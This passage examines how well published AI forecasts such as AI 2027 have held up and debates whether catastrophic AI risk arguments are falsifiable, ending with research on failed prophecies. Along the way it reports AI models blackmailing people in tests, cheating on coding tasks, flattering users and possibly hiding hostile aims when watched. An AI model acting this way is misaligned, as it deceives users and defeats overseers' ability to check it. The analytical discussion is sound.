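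That is a reasonable argument, but the choice affects the conclusion a lot. The scenario's takeoff lasts through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. The project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, the same calculation gives May 2027 to July 2028. The project also made a version that allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. If a writer chooses the weights before publication, readers can't suspect that they were chosen to suit the result.

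The time-horizon result depended on which of the project's own curves progress was compared with. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. Progress was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve the project had shown readers on its graph, which contained an error. Since readers could judge only the forecast they were shown, 0.66 seems the fairer score for the published prediction, with 1.04 as evidence about the underlying model.

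The figure for AI's speed-up of research, which the project calls uplift, misled at least one careful reader. Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17% of what the project had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the slope was about as expected and that the whole line had moved down. After publication, a randomised trial by the evaluator METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, so the project lowered its estimate of where uplift had started. Suppose a forecaster expects uplift to rise from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and it instead rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase matches the prediction, but measured from the published starting point, there has been no progress. Lifland separately described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 0.83. A project member later commented that the grading had arguably treated the uplift forecast ["unfairly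 harshly"](#).

Second Thoughts also quoted a figure of 80% for revenue, but that was the average of two results. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, while valuation had moved at 44% of the predicted pace. Nearly half of the quantitative predictions were about compute, which outsiders can barely observe. AI companies say little about their training runs, so the project had to guess, and it described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

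The project found most of the qualitative predictions on pace. It had imagined advertisements for AI agents that order a burrito, and OpenAI launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip. It had also expected coding agents to take instructions through the workplace apps Slack and Teams. This hadn't happened much, but agents were working more autonomously, so the project judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct, although its literal wording was wrong. Nobody had specified beforehand whether the spirit or the wording would count.

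*AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote excluded behaviour that users had prompted. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI 2027 project thought this was as extreme as the earlier incidents, but users' prompts and Grok's own behaviour had both contributed, and the footnote did not cover cases with both causes. The project called the incident a potential counterexample and did not decide whether the prediction had failed.

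### Grading it again

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but Lifland and colleagues had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions. They also left out the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and split uplift into public and internal figures. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but judging how good the forecast was requires keeping the old misses on the list.

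The largest error was in a survey measure of how much AI was on the public's mind, which had not moved. The AI Futures Project thought AI had plainly become more prominent over the year and wondered whether it had chosen the wrong measure. It may have, but it would have had less reason to look for another if the survey had shown a jump. The project accepted a clearer miss on China, where the scenario had the Communist Party consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026. It inferred from the lack of news that this had not happened, writing that it "probably would have heard by now".

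In November the comparison reversed on one measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's own contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large below 4% even in their most aggressive model. If METR is right, the logarithmic penalty for that forecast is at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The scenario itself can't be scored this way because it contains no probabilities.

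### Outside graders

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, divided the scenario into 53 predictions. By April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its creator added up the first three groups and reported that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were doing well.

Other figures are just as easy to defend. Only 26% of the predictions had been confirmed. Leaving out the nine that nobody could test yet raises the 51% to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. An "on track" verdict is itself a forecast, because the event hasn't happened.

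The tracker's creator found that most capabilities were arriving later than predicted, but that developments in safety, security and governance were arriving earlier. The main example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI did. In August the project graded its governance and security predictions less favourably. It had been wrong about China, and it judged that leading AI companies had not reached the level of security it had predicted. The two gradings were done four months apart and assessed different sentences. Where they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tracker's creator used the project's own grades as a reference point.

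*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), another outside review, was more favorable than the project's own assessment. It called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and said everything due in August was "essentially realized" by the end of September. But August was only four months after publication, so a one-month delay meant the predictions took 25% longer than expected to come true. The SWE-bench score was still four points below the prediction in December.

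Graders of *Situational Awareness* have varied at least as much. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had the AI model Claude pick out the essay's key claims and check them against the evidence, with Google's Gemini criticising the results. *How did Leopold do?* named AI revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader answered that this was within a factor of two and that it wasn't yet April. If revenue grew fivefold a year, the low end of what Lifland and colleagues later assumed for the leading AI company, it would reach $100 billion in about four months, so a grader who measured pace would have called the prediction slightly late.

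*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) sorts the predictions by subject and counts eight about technology and infrastructure as confirmed and eight about politics and economics as false. One of the confirmed predictions, that electricity would be the binding constraint on AI, has no obvious threshold. The evidence for another, a trillion-dollar market for AI computing, is the chipmaker AMD's estimate of potential sales. The tally also gives a saturated science test as much weight as a failed claim about world politics.

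Some verdicts depend on how broadly one reads a prediction. Aschenbrenner expected open-source AI to fall behind. The best models are still proprietary, which fits a narrow reading. But freely available Chinese models are only months behind, which is hard to reconcile with his larger argument that secrecy would give the US a lasting lead.

### Partial credit

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed on a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The report publishes two hit rates, one with no credit for partials and one with half credit. The last column of this table adds a third, with full credit.

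| Predictions | Partials as misses | Half credit | Partials as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| Made in 2024 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Made in 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

On the strict count, accuracy fell by more than half between the last two years. On the generous count it didn't change.

Half credit also rewards predictions with several parts. A prediction with three independent conditions, each 60% likely, has a 22% chance of being fully right and a 6% chance of being wholly wrong. Otherwise it gets half a point, so its expected score is 58%, nearly three times its chance of coming true. Splitting it into three claims and scoring each would keep the information and remove this advantage.

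The State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of predictions graded partially correct. It also argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions are about unusual events. That is fair, but nobody can determine the right benchmark without stated probabilities. A 48% hit rate is very good for events the writers thought 20% likely and poor for events they thought 90% likely. One entry on the report's list for 2027 reads only "AGI 2027.", so next year's graders will have to define AGI.

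### Marking one's own work

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, which put 86% in the first two groups. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Fewer than half of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". When Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, more than half of the ratings were "false", the lowest on the scale.

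The lists differ, and volunteers can be wrong too, but a gap this large suggests that Kurzweil interpreted his own words generously. Writers remember what they meant by a vague sentence, and hindsight can change that memory.

Self-graders sometimes judge their own predictions too harshly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reassesses the writer's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs in the summer, the writer decided that the prediction had "clearly fallen", then looked again and found the case more ambiguous. The AI Futures Project also counted its uplift estimate against itself when it could have changed the baseline without saying so. Both published enough detail for readers to dispute the verdicts, which matters more than whether the grader was an insider.

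### Grades for the wrong part

The most important claims in *AI 2027* are about whether AI systems will share their developers' aims, and the 65% headline figure covers none of them. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the benchmark and revenue forecasts are graded rigorously, but nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

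Even predictions that can be graded may not distinguish between opposing views. Second Thoughts wrote that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, messier path would make the same forecasts until AGI arrives. Lifland objected that anyone who looked carefully would find plenty of earlier evidence, and the blog softened its claim to say the forecasts would not diverge "much". Suppose believers in the scenario had given each of five developments in 2025 an 80% chance, and sceptics had given each 70%. If all five happened, and they were independent, the likelihood ratio would be (0.8/0.7)⁵, or about 2 to 1 in the believers' favour. That would raise an undecided reader's confidence in the believers' view only from 50% to 66%.

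## What the charge of unfalsifiability amounts to

Some critics of the most pessimistic writers on AI say that the pessimists' theory cannot be tested, which is a stronger complaint than saying that early evidence barely separates the two sides. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the stronger complaint against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The paper calls the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" and its method closer to theology than to science. Barnett and his colleagues founded Mechanize to automate work with AI, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world.

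### Popper's criterion

The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to distinguish scientific theories from other kinds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he proposed that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would show it to be false. One of his main examples was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted how far the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars near it. Newton's theory predicted a different shift, so when Arthur Eddington measured the shift during the solar eclipse of 1919, at least one of the theories had to fail. Popper contrasted this with Freud's psychoanalysis. A Freudian could explain both a man who drowns a child (repression) and a man who dives in to save one (sublimation), so neither act could count against the theory.

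Under this definition, whether a claim is falsifiable depends a lot on its wording. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but nothing refutes "there is a black swan somewhere", because there is always another place to look. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, points out that a claim can therefore be falsifiable when its denial is not. A prediction that something will happen, with no date, is unfalsifiable in the same way. It is also easy to make a claim that is falsifiable but worthless, such as "AI will kill everyone by next Tuesday". Norton notes that nineteenth-century flat-earth writers made claims about distances in the southern oceans that any sailor could check.

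Popper thought that unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful and could become scientific. Astronomers at first had no way to test Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, but they found tests later. Popper also accepted that every test has to stop at some report of an observation that scientists agree to accept. In forecasting, resolution criteria and a resolver provide that stopping point. If two camps can't agree on whether a given system is superintelligent, no event will convince both that a claim about superintelligence is false.

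### Blame, patches and probabilities

Before Popper wrote, the French physicist Pierre Duhem saw that refutation is difficult because nobody can derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these or the hypothesis is wrong, but not which. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended this to all knowledge. He argued that our statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", and that a person can hold on to any one of them "come what may" by changing enough of the others, if necessary by dismissing an observation as a hallucination.

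Astronomers have defended Newton's theory by supposing that there were unknown planets, with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit the theory implied, they supposed that an unseen planet was the cause, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

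Suppose someone believes that current training gives AI systems aims that conflict with ours. To predict that users will catch a chatbot plotting, they must also assume that the chatbot can plot, has something to gain by acting now, and can't tell when people are watching. If no plots turn up, they can drop one of these assumptions and keep the original belief. Likewise, a sceptic who believes that AI gets safer with each version can blame an alarming incident on one company's carelessness.

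Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought that scientists constantly protect their theories from contrary evidence and are often right to. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) describes a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that its supporters adjust when something goes wrong. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjustments yield surprising new predictions that come true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to forecast the return of a comet decades ahead. He called it degenerating if they only explain facts already known. His example was Marxism, whose supporters explained workers' rising living standards with a theory of imperialism devised afterwards.

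Lakatos also advised patience, since a good programme may need decades to produce its first success. He thought it honest to stay with a degenerating programme as long as its supporters keep the record public. This advice is fair to young theories, but it includes no rule for when to give up. Earlier, in *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) had argued that no theory counts as falsified until a better one exists. The better theory must explain what the old one got right and predict facts that the old one made improbable or ruled out, and some of those predictions must have come true. On this account, falsification is partly "a multiple relation between competing theories".

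Probabilities make strict refutation impossible even when nobody patches the theory. Suppose a theory gives each of three independent events a 90% chance, and none of them happens. If the theory is right, the chance of three misses is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, which is unlikely but still possible. How strongly the misses count for or against the theory depends on the rival it is compared with. A rival that gave each event 50% made three misses 125 times as likely, so the evidence favours the rival by 125 to 1. Against a rival that gave each event 95%, the same three misses favour the first theory by 8 to 1.

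Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, replace Popper's yes-or-no test with a matter of degree. For two views A and B and an observation E,

odds on A over B after E = odds before × P(E given A) / P(E given B).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. The more it differs from 1, the more strongly E tests the two views against each other. If both views give E the same probability, E can't help decide between them. This rule captures much of what Popper admired in Eddington's measurement, although he rejected the idea that evidence can make a theory probable. Lakatos's surprising fact is one that the new theory makes much more probable than the old one did.

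### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett and colleagues' argument has seven steps.

1. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems trained roughly as they are now will end up with aims very unlike ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect.
2. Such a prediction is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. The evidence need not be an actual unfriendly superintelligence, which would be an unreasonable thing to demand.
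3. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that anyone can test on earlier systems, it is functionally unfalsifiable.
4. Present systems ought to tell us something. Millions of people use them every day in situations that never came up in training, often after giving them new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.
5. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this, because developers trained the chatbots over and over to sound friendly, and many different aims could lie behind friendly talk.
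6. Anyone could explain away any good behaviour like that. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, the second idea is implausible.
7. The two men have a habit of doing this. They foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and afterwards they said that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

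Steps 3 and 4 are hard to reconcile. If the theory implies nothing about present systems, their good behaviour can't count against it, but if it "would most naturally predict" plots by now, as the essay puts it, then it is testable and is doing badly. Both steps can hold only if the theory once implied bad behaviour and its defenders patched it with a new assumption when little appeared. Lakatos made that complaint about Marxism. Whether it is fair here depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before language models existed. The essay quotes none of it, so a reader can't tell whether the pessimists made a prediction that failed or the critics inferred one for them.

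Generous colleagues and poisoners would both hand round cookies, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the cookies also provide almost no evidence about which kind of colleague this is. We eat them because we know from long experience of offices that poisoners are extremely rare. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. The analogy therefore supports the pessimists' point that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly aims, but the two sides still disagree about how probable hostile aims were to begin with.

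In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and write that these "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Barnett and colleagues think the behaviour looks human. If seeing such cases raises confidence in a theory, not seeing them should have lowered it. Suppose an undecided reader thinks such cases were 90% likely to turn up by 2025 if the theory is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. Seeing them should raise the reader's confidence in the theory from 50% to 60%. If none had turned up, it should have fallen to 20%.

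A pessimist can consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for the theory and good behaviour as weak evidence against it. But if bad behaviour is evidence, good behaviour must be too. If the cases in the appendix are evidence at all, the theory has implications for present systems, so the charge that it has none is wrong.

### What the pessimists can say back

Being hard to test doesn't make a claim false. Norton gives the example of atoms, which their proponents for centuries described as too small to detect. He thinks people were right to be concerned that this made the theory unfalsifiable, but atoms existed all along. Treating every untestable claim as false would also lead to contradictions. If nobody can yet test whether superintelligence would be deadly, nobody can test whether it would be safe either, and the two claims can't both be false. The example of atoms only supports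 keeping the possibility open, though, because a Greek philosopher who was 95% sure of atoms would have been right without good reason.

Barnett and colleagues' Mechanize essay points to the absence of plots by AI models. A commenter, S.K., replied that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad aims would gain nothing by trying. S.K. added that the best models can probably tell when someone is testing them. A reader of the essay's Effective Altruism Forum copy similarly said that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do provoke it in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial.

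These are assumptions from the protective belt, and they could pass Lakatos's test of predicting something new. If models behave well because they have nothing to gain by misbehaving, they should behave worse as their chances of getting away with it improve. Someone who thinks training has given them good aims would not expect that. A pessimist who makes this prediction in advance makes the theory easier to test, while one who mentions the models' weakness only to explain away their good behaviour makes it harder to test.

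S.K. responds to the accusation in step 7 by arguing that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give a very powerful AI. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge, because S.K. doesn't discuss past predictions.

Another defence is that the pessimists did make risky predictions, but the people who disagreed with those predictions were not the current critics. One LessWrong commenter compared the debate to a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who said the fire would kill the dog also said it would grow, and they were right against everyone who expected it to go out. Their correct prediction doesn't refute someone who agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will survive. Similarly, when most people doubted it, pessimists predicted that human-level AI was possible within our lifetimes and that it would act more like an agent than a tool. A critic answered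 that others, such as Ray Kurzweil, had made the same broad forecasts, and that some claims more specific to the pessimists now look wrong, such as the idea that clever algorithms would matter more than computing power. The commenter estimated that algorithms account for about half of recent progress.

The pessimists deserve credit for the successes, but those successes do little to support their case against Barnett. Suppose a reader once thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 30% chance of killing everyone if it came, for a 6% chance of catastrophe. If progress in AI raises the first figure to 80%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 24%, and the pessimists can fairly count that in their favor. But they and Barnett disagree about the 30%, which hasn't changed.

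### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Barnett had already made the complaint in the comments under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. In that post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, announced that it would try to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Barnett wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely offer new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theories appear unfalsifiable.

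Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, thought this charge misused the word "unfalsifiable". In his view, falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. Calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, which is then equally unfalsifiable. He thought critics should instead say that their theory and the pessimists' make the same predictions until it is nearly too late, which is unfortunate for everyone but no reason to prefer either theory.

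Another commenter disagreed and offered two examples. In the first, one theory predicts that Jesus will come again and another predicts that he won't. If he comes tomorrow, the second theory is refuted, but if he doesn't, neither is, because he may come later. Only the denial can be falsified within a fixed period, so the relation can't be symmetric. In the second example, one theory implies that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and a third that it could be either. Looking up can refute the first or the second but not the third. The commenter preferred the usual definition, which is close to Popper's, and suggested calling two theories "indistinguishable" when they predict the same things.

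Kokotajlo replied that a believer in the Second Coming must give it some chance of happening tomorrow, so each day without it counts slightly against the belief. That evidence is weak, like the evidence from a year without an AI takeover, whereas a return would settle the matter at once. So the commenter is right that decisive evidence could favor only one of the two theories, although Kokotajlo is also right that whatever counts against one counts equally for the other.

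The third sky theory fares better on Kokotajlo's account than the commenter allowed, because evidence can still count against it. If it gives green and not-green 50% each, a blue sky is 2-to-1 evidence for the theory that ruled out green. No observation can refute a theory that allows for everything, but such a theory becomes less probable relative to any rival whose riskier prediction turns out to be right.

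Kokotajlo also objected that the usual definition would make standard cosmology unfalsifiable. Standard cosmology allows a tiny chance that random particles will form a brain with any possible experience, so strictly speaking no experience contradicts it. The commenter answered that cosmologists can assume they are not such brains. As with Quine's point about hallucination, this means that even the strict definition works only once people agree on what to assume. The two were fairly close by the end, when the commenter accepted that a hypothesis which makes no new predictions and allows everything its rivals allow is unfalsifiable relative to them.

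### Both definitions applied to both sides

On the strict definition, the undated claim "AI will kill everyone" is unfalsifiable because no observation could contradict it, and nobody would be left to record it if it came true. If the claim adds "by the end of 2035", anyone alive on January 1, 2036 could refute it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", has the same form as "all swans are white", and one superintelligence with living people around it would be a counterexample. The claim would still need a definition of superintelligence and a time limit, or a defender could say that the AI had not acted yet. With those added, it is falsifiable by Popper's standard, though nobody could refute it until a superintelligence had been built.

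Barnett and his colleagues expect developers to make AI safe by iteration, releasing versions and fixing problems as they appear, as engineers did with cars and planes. This prediction has no date either. An accident wouldn't contradict it, since the process is supposed to work by finding problems, and a determined optimist could treat even a disaster with thousands of deaths as a problem to fix in the next version. Strictly, only a loss of control that nobody could reverse would refute the claim, and by then it would be too late to use the result.

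Kokotajlo's definition concerns where the two sides expect different things before that point. They agree about a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can work on an AI while it is too weak to resist, but they worry that the result has to hold on the first try once the AI is strong enough to win. Barnett and his colleagues cite the growing obedience of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that iteration works. But someone who expects methods to work on weak systems and fail on strong ones would also expect those models to become more obedient, so this evidence leaves each view about as untested against the other.

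The essay does suggest where to look for evidence. It says there will be no sharp line between "before" and "after", and compares future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. If AI systems spend a long time in that middle range, developers will meet some that resist correction and will try to fix them. Suppose an optimist gives each fix a 90% chance of lasting through the next version and a pessimist gives it 60%. If five independent fixes all last, the evidence favours the optimist by (0.9/0.6)⁵, or about 8 to 1. If all five fail, it favours the pessimist by (0.4/0.1)⁵, or 1,024 to 1. These probabilities are invented, and the essay gives none. A pessimist would also have to say beforehand how to tell a lasting fix from one that merely taught the system to hide the problem.

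### Confidence without an early test

In 2024 Barnett put the chance that AI would destroy humanity this century below 20%, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused development. Going from 20% to 80% requires evidence or argument strong enough to multiply the odds by 16. If the behaviour of present systems provides almost no evidence about the aims of future ones, nearly all of that increase has to come from theoretical argument.

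As one commenter in the exchange pointed out, a mathematician can learn something new through argument, without observing anything. But others can check a proof one step at a time, while the case for catastrophe rests on informal reasoning and analogy, and people who have studied it for years still disagree about which steps hold.

Yudkowsky's answer, as Barnett reported it, is that endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. Others in the exchange gave examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. A person who can't predict the chess program Stockfish's moves can still be sure that it will win. The examples are sound, but we can be confident about these endpoints because many similar cases have already ended. Physicists have watched vast numbers of atoms decay, and Stockfish has a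 long record of beating people. There are no such cases for superintelligence.

Without such a record, a forecaster who knows how something will end can usually also predict some of what will happen first. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also predicted how many it would infect within two.

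The charge of unfalsifiability still holds against anyone who is highly confident without an early test, including optimists. Lowering the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 1% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to 1, which is stronger than pessimists need to go from 20% to 80%. Well-behaved chatbots can't provide that evidence if both sides expected them. Someone who stays at 10% or 20% because the evidence is thin doesn't need a ratio like that. That person might still want to slow AI down, since many people would consider a 10% chance of it killing everyone reason enough.

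Kokotajlo thought that talk of falsifiability was more useful for judging people than for judging theories. Fortune-tellers and pundits take care to predict only what their listeners already expect, and a forecaster who does the same deserves less trust. He considered MIRI better than the average intellectual in this respect, though not among the best.

Kokotajlo also asked Barnett whether the complaint applied to his own views, which were similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He put the probability of literal extinction below 50%, but thought that something comparably bad was more likely than not. Barnett said he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

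## How believers and experts reinterpret failed predictions

Anyone who makes detailed predictions will get some wrong and then have to explain why. Psychologists and scholars of religion have studied these explanations since the 1950s, at first mainly in small groups that expected the end of the world. The most famous study is now in serious doubt.

### Dorothy Martin's flood

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter describe Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand to write messages. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician who lost his university job for promoting her teachings, and his wife Lillian. The researchers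 and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

No saucers came. Early on the 21st Martin wrote down a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members had turned away most reporters until then, but now they contacted the press themselves. Festinger and his colleagues took this as confirmation of their theory that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, will respond to clear disproof by believing more firmly and trying harder to convert others. New converts would ease what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict.

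In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) reviewed Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of research notes, and concluded that every major claim in the book is false. The book's theory predicts that believers recruit more after a prophecy fails, and *When Prophecy Fails* describes the group's earlier efforts as slight. It reports that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's August letter about the flood had published it, but Kelly found the letter in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Martin had also reported messages in the spring telling her to spread the news, and the group had tried to win over a book publisher.

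The book treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. A cemetery plot salesman who called in early December got more than an hour of Martin's teaching, and the psychologists counted this as part of a period of little recruiting. An air force sergeant who called on December 18 got an hour and a half, and they used his visit as an example of the group's vigorous recruiting. One promised pick-up had failed by then, but the predicted flood was still three days away.

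According to Kelly, the group fell apart after the flood date. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy or the message that cancelled the flood.

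The researchers had also helped produce what they reported. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and gave him a high spiritual rank, and Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, gave a speech in which he said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin then brightened and wrote the message about the light. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of her own prophecy.

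This evidence of interference is the strongest part of Kelly's case, because it comes from the researchers' own notes. The evidence that the believers stopped believing is more mixed. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. Charles Laughead told the same UFO magazine that perhaps it was "our spirits that were lifted", which looks more like a new interpretation than a retraction. Martin's remark that she hadn't expected a physical rescue can be read the same way. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, quotes a 1985 message from Martin, three decades after the failure, that warns of fires, winds and floods "as raging torrents" but gives no date for them.

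In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas similarly objected that Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruitment and should have paid more attention to how the Laugheads' and Martin's commitment to UFOs deepened after the prediction failed. Kelly replies that Festinger and his colleagues themselves counted the followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return in 1844, as proved wrong about the date but not about Christianity. By that standard, Kelly argues, a general belief in aliens shouldn't count as belief in Martin's flood.

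Psychologists have also defended the wider theory. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a New Yorker article on the controversy, Eddie Harmon-Jones argued that Festinger never predicted that belief would always intensify or that it would stay intense. The 1956 book listed five conditions under which belief should intensify. Harmon-Jones also pointed to thousands of later experiments, including one from 1975 in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God came to believe more strongly in his divinity. This is a sensible defence of cognitive dissonance in general, but it doesn't make the book's account of what happened in Martin's house more reliable.

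A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that if Kelly is right, three psychologists made a surprising prediction, watched it fail, reinterpreted the evidence and then persuaded many people that they had been right. That would make them a better example of their theory than Martin was. The comparison is imperfect, because academics have careers to advance and their prediction was much harder to check than Martin's prediction of a flood.

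### How often groups survive

Melton had recommended discarding the claim about recruitment long before Kelly saw the archive, since no later study had confirmed it. He thought groups usually survive a failed prophecy by *spiritualising* it instead, deciding that the event did happen, but on a level nobody can see.

His clearest example is the Universal Link, a network of groups formed around the visions of an Englishman, Richard Grave. In the 1960s a figure calling itself "Truth" told Grave that it would reveal itself by Christmas morning 1967 "through the medium of nuclear evolution". Members expected something visible, probably involving atomic energy. When nothing happened, a leader in Michigan named Nellie Cain wrote that people had taken the words too literally and should have looked for their inner meaning. A year later she reported a great outpouring of spiritual energy. The prophecy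 no longer predicted a public event by a known date, so nothing could show it to be false.

The Millerites also reinterpreted a failed prediction. They expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. When he did not, their leader, William Miller, wrote, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." Most of his followers did not admit error. One of them, Hiram Edson, concluded that the date was right but that Christ had instead entered the inner room of a temple in heaven. The people who accepted this explanation became the Seventh-day Adventists.

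Melton also described how members repair the group itself. In a case that Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied, about 135 members of a Pentecostal church spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. When they came out, their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" and they said yes. They then reread the recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They did not try harder than before to recruit people.

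In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson reached a view close to Melton's. He concluded that Festinger and his colleagues were right that many groups survive failed predictions, but for much more complicated reasons than they had thought (quoted in Aphelis' *If six o'clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*).

Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that this literature suffers from survivorship bias. A church that lasts for a century leaves buildings, books and members to interview, while a group that breaks up in two weeks may leave nothing. Suppose 100 groups have a failed prophecy and 20 survive. If scholars hear of 90% of the survivors and 10% of the rest, they will know of 18 groups that survived and 8 that broke up, so the survival rate will look like 69% instead of 20%.

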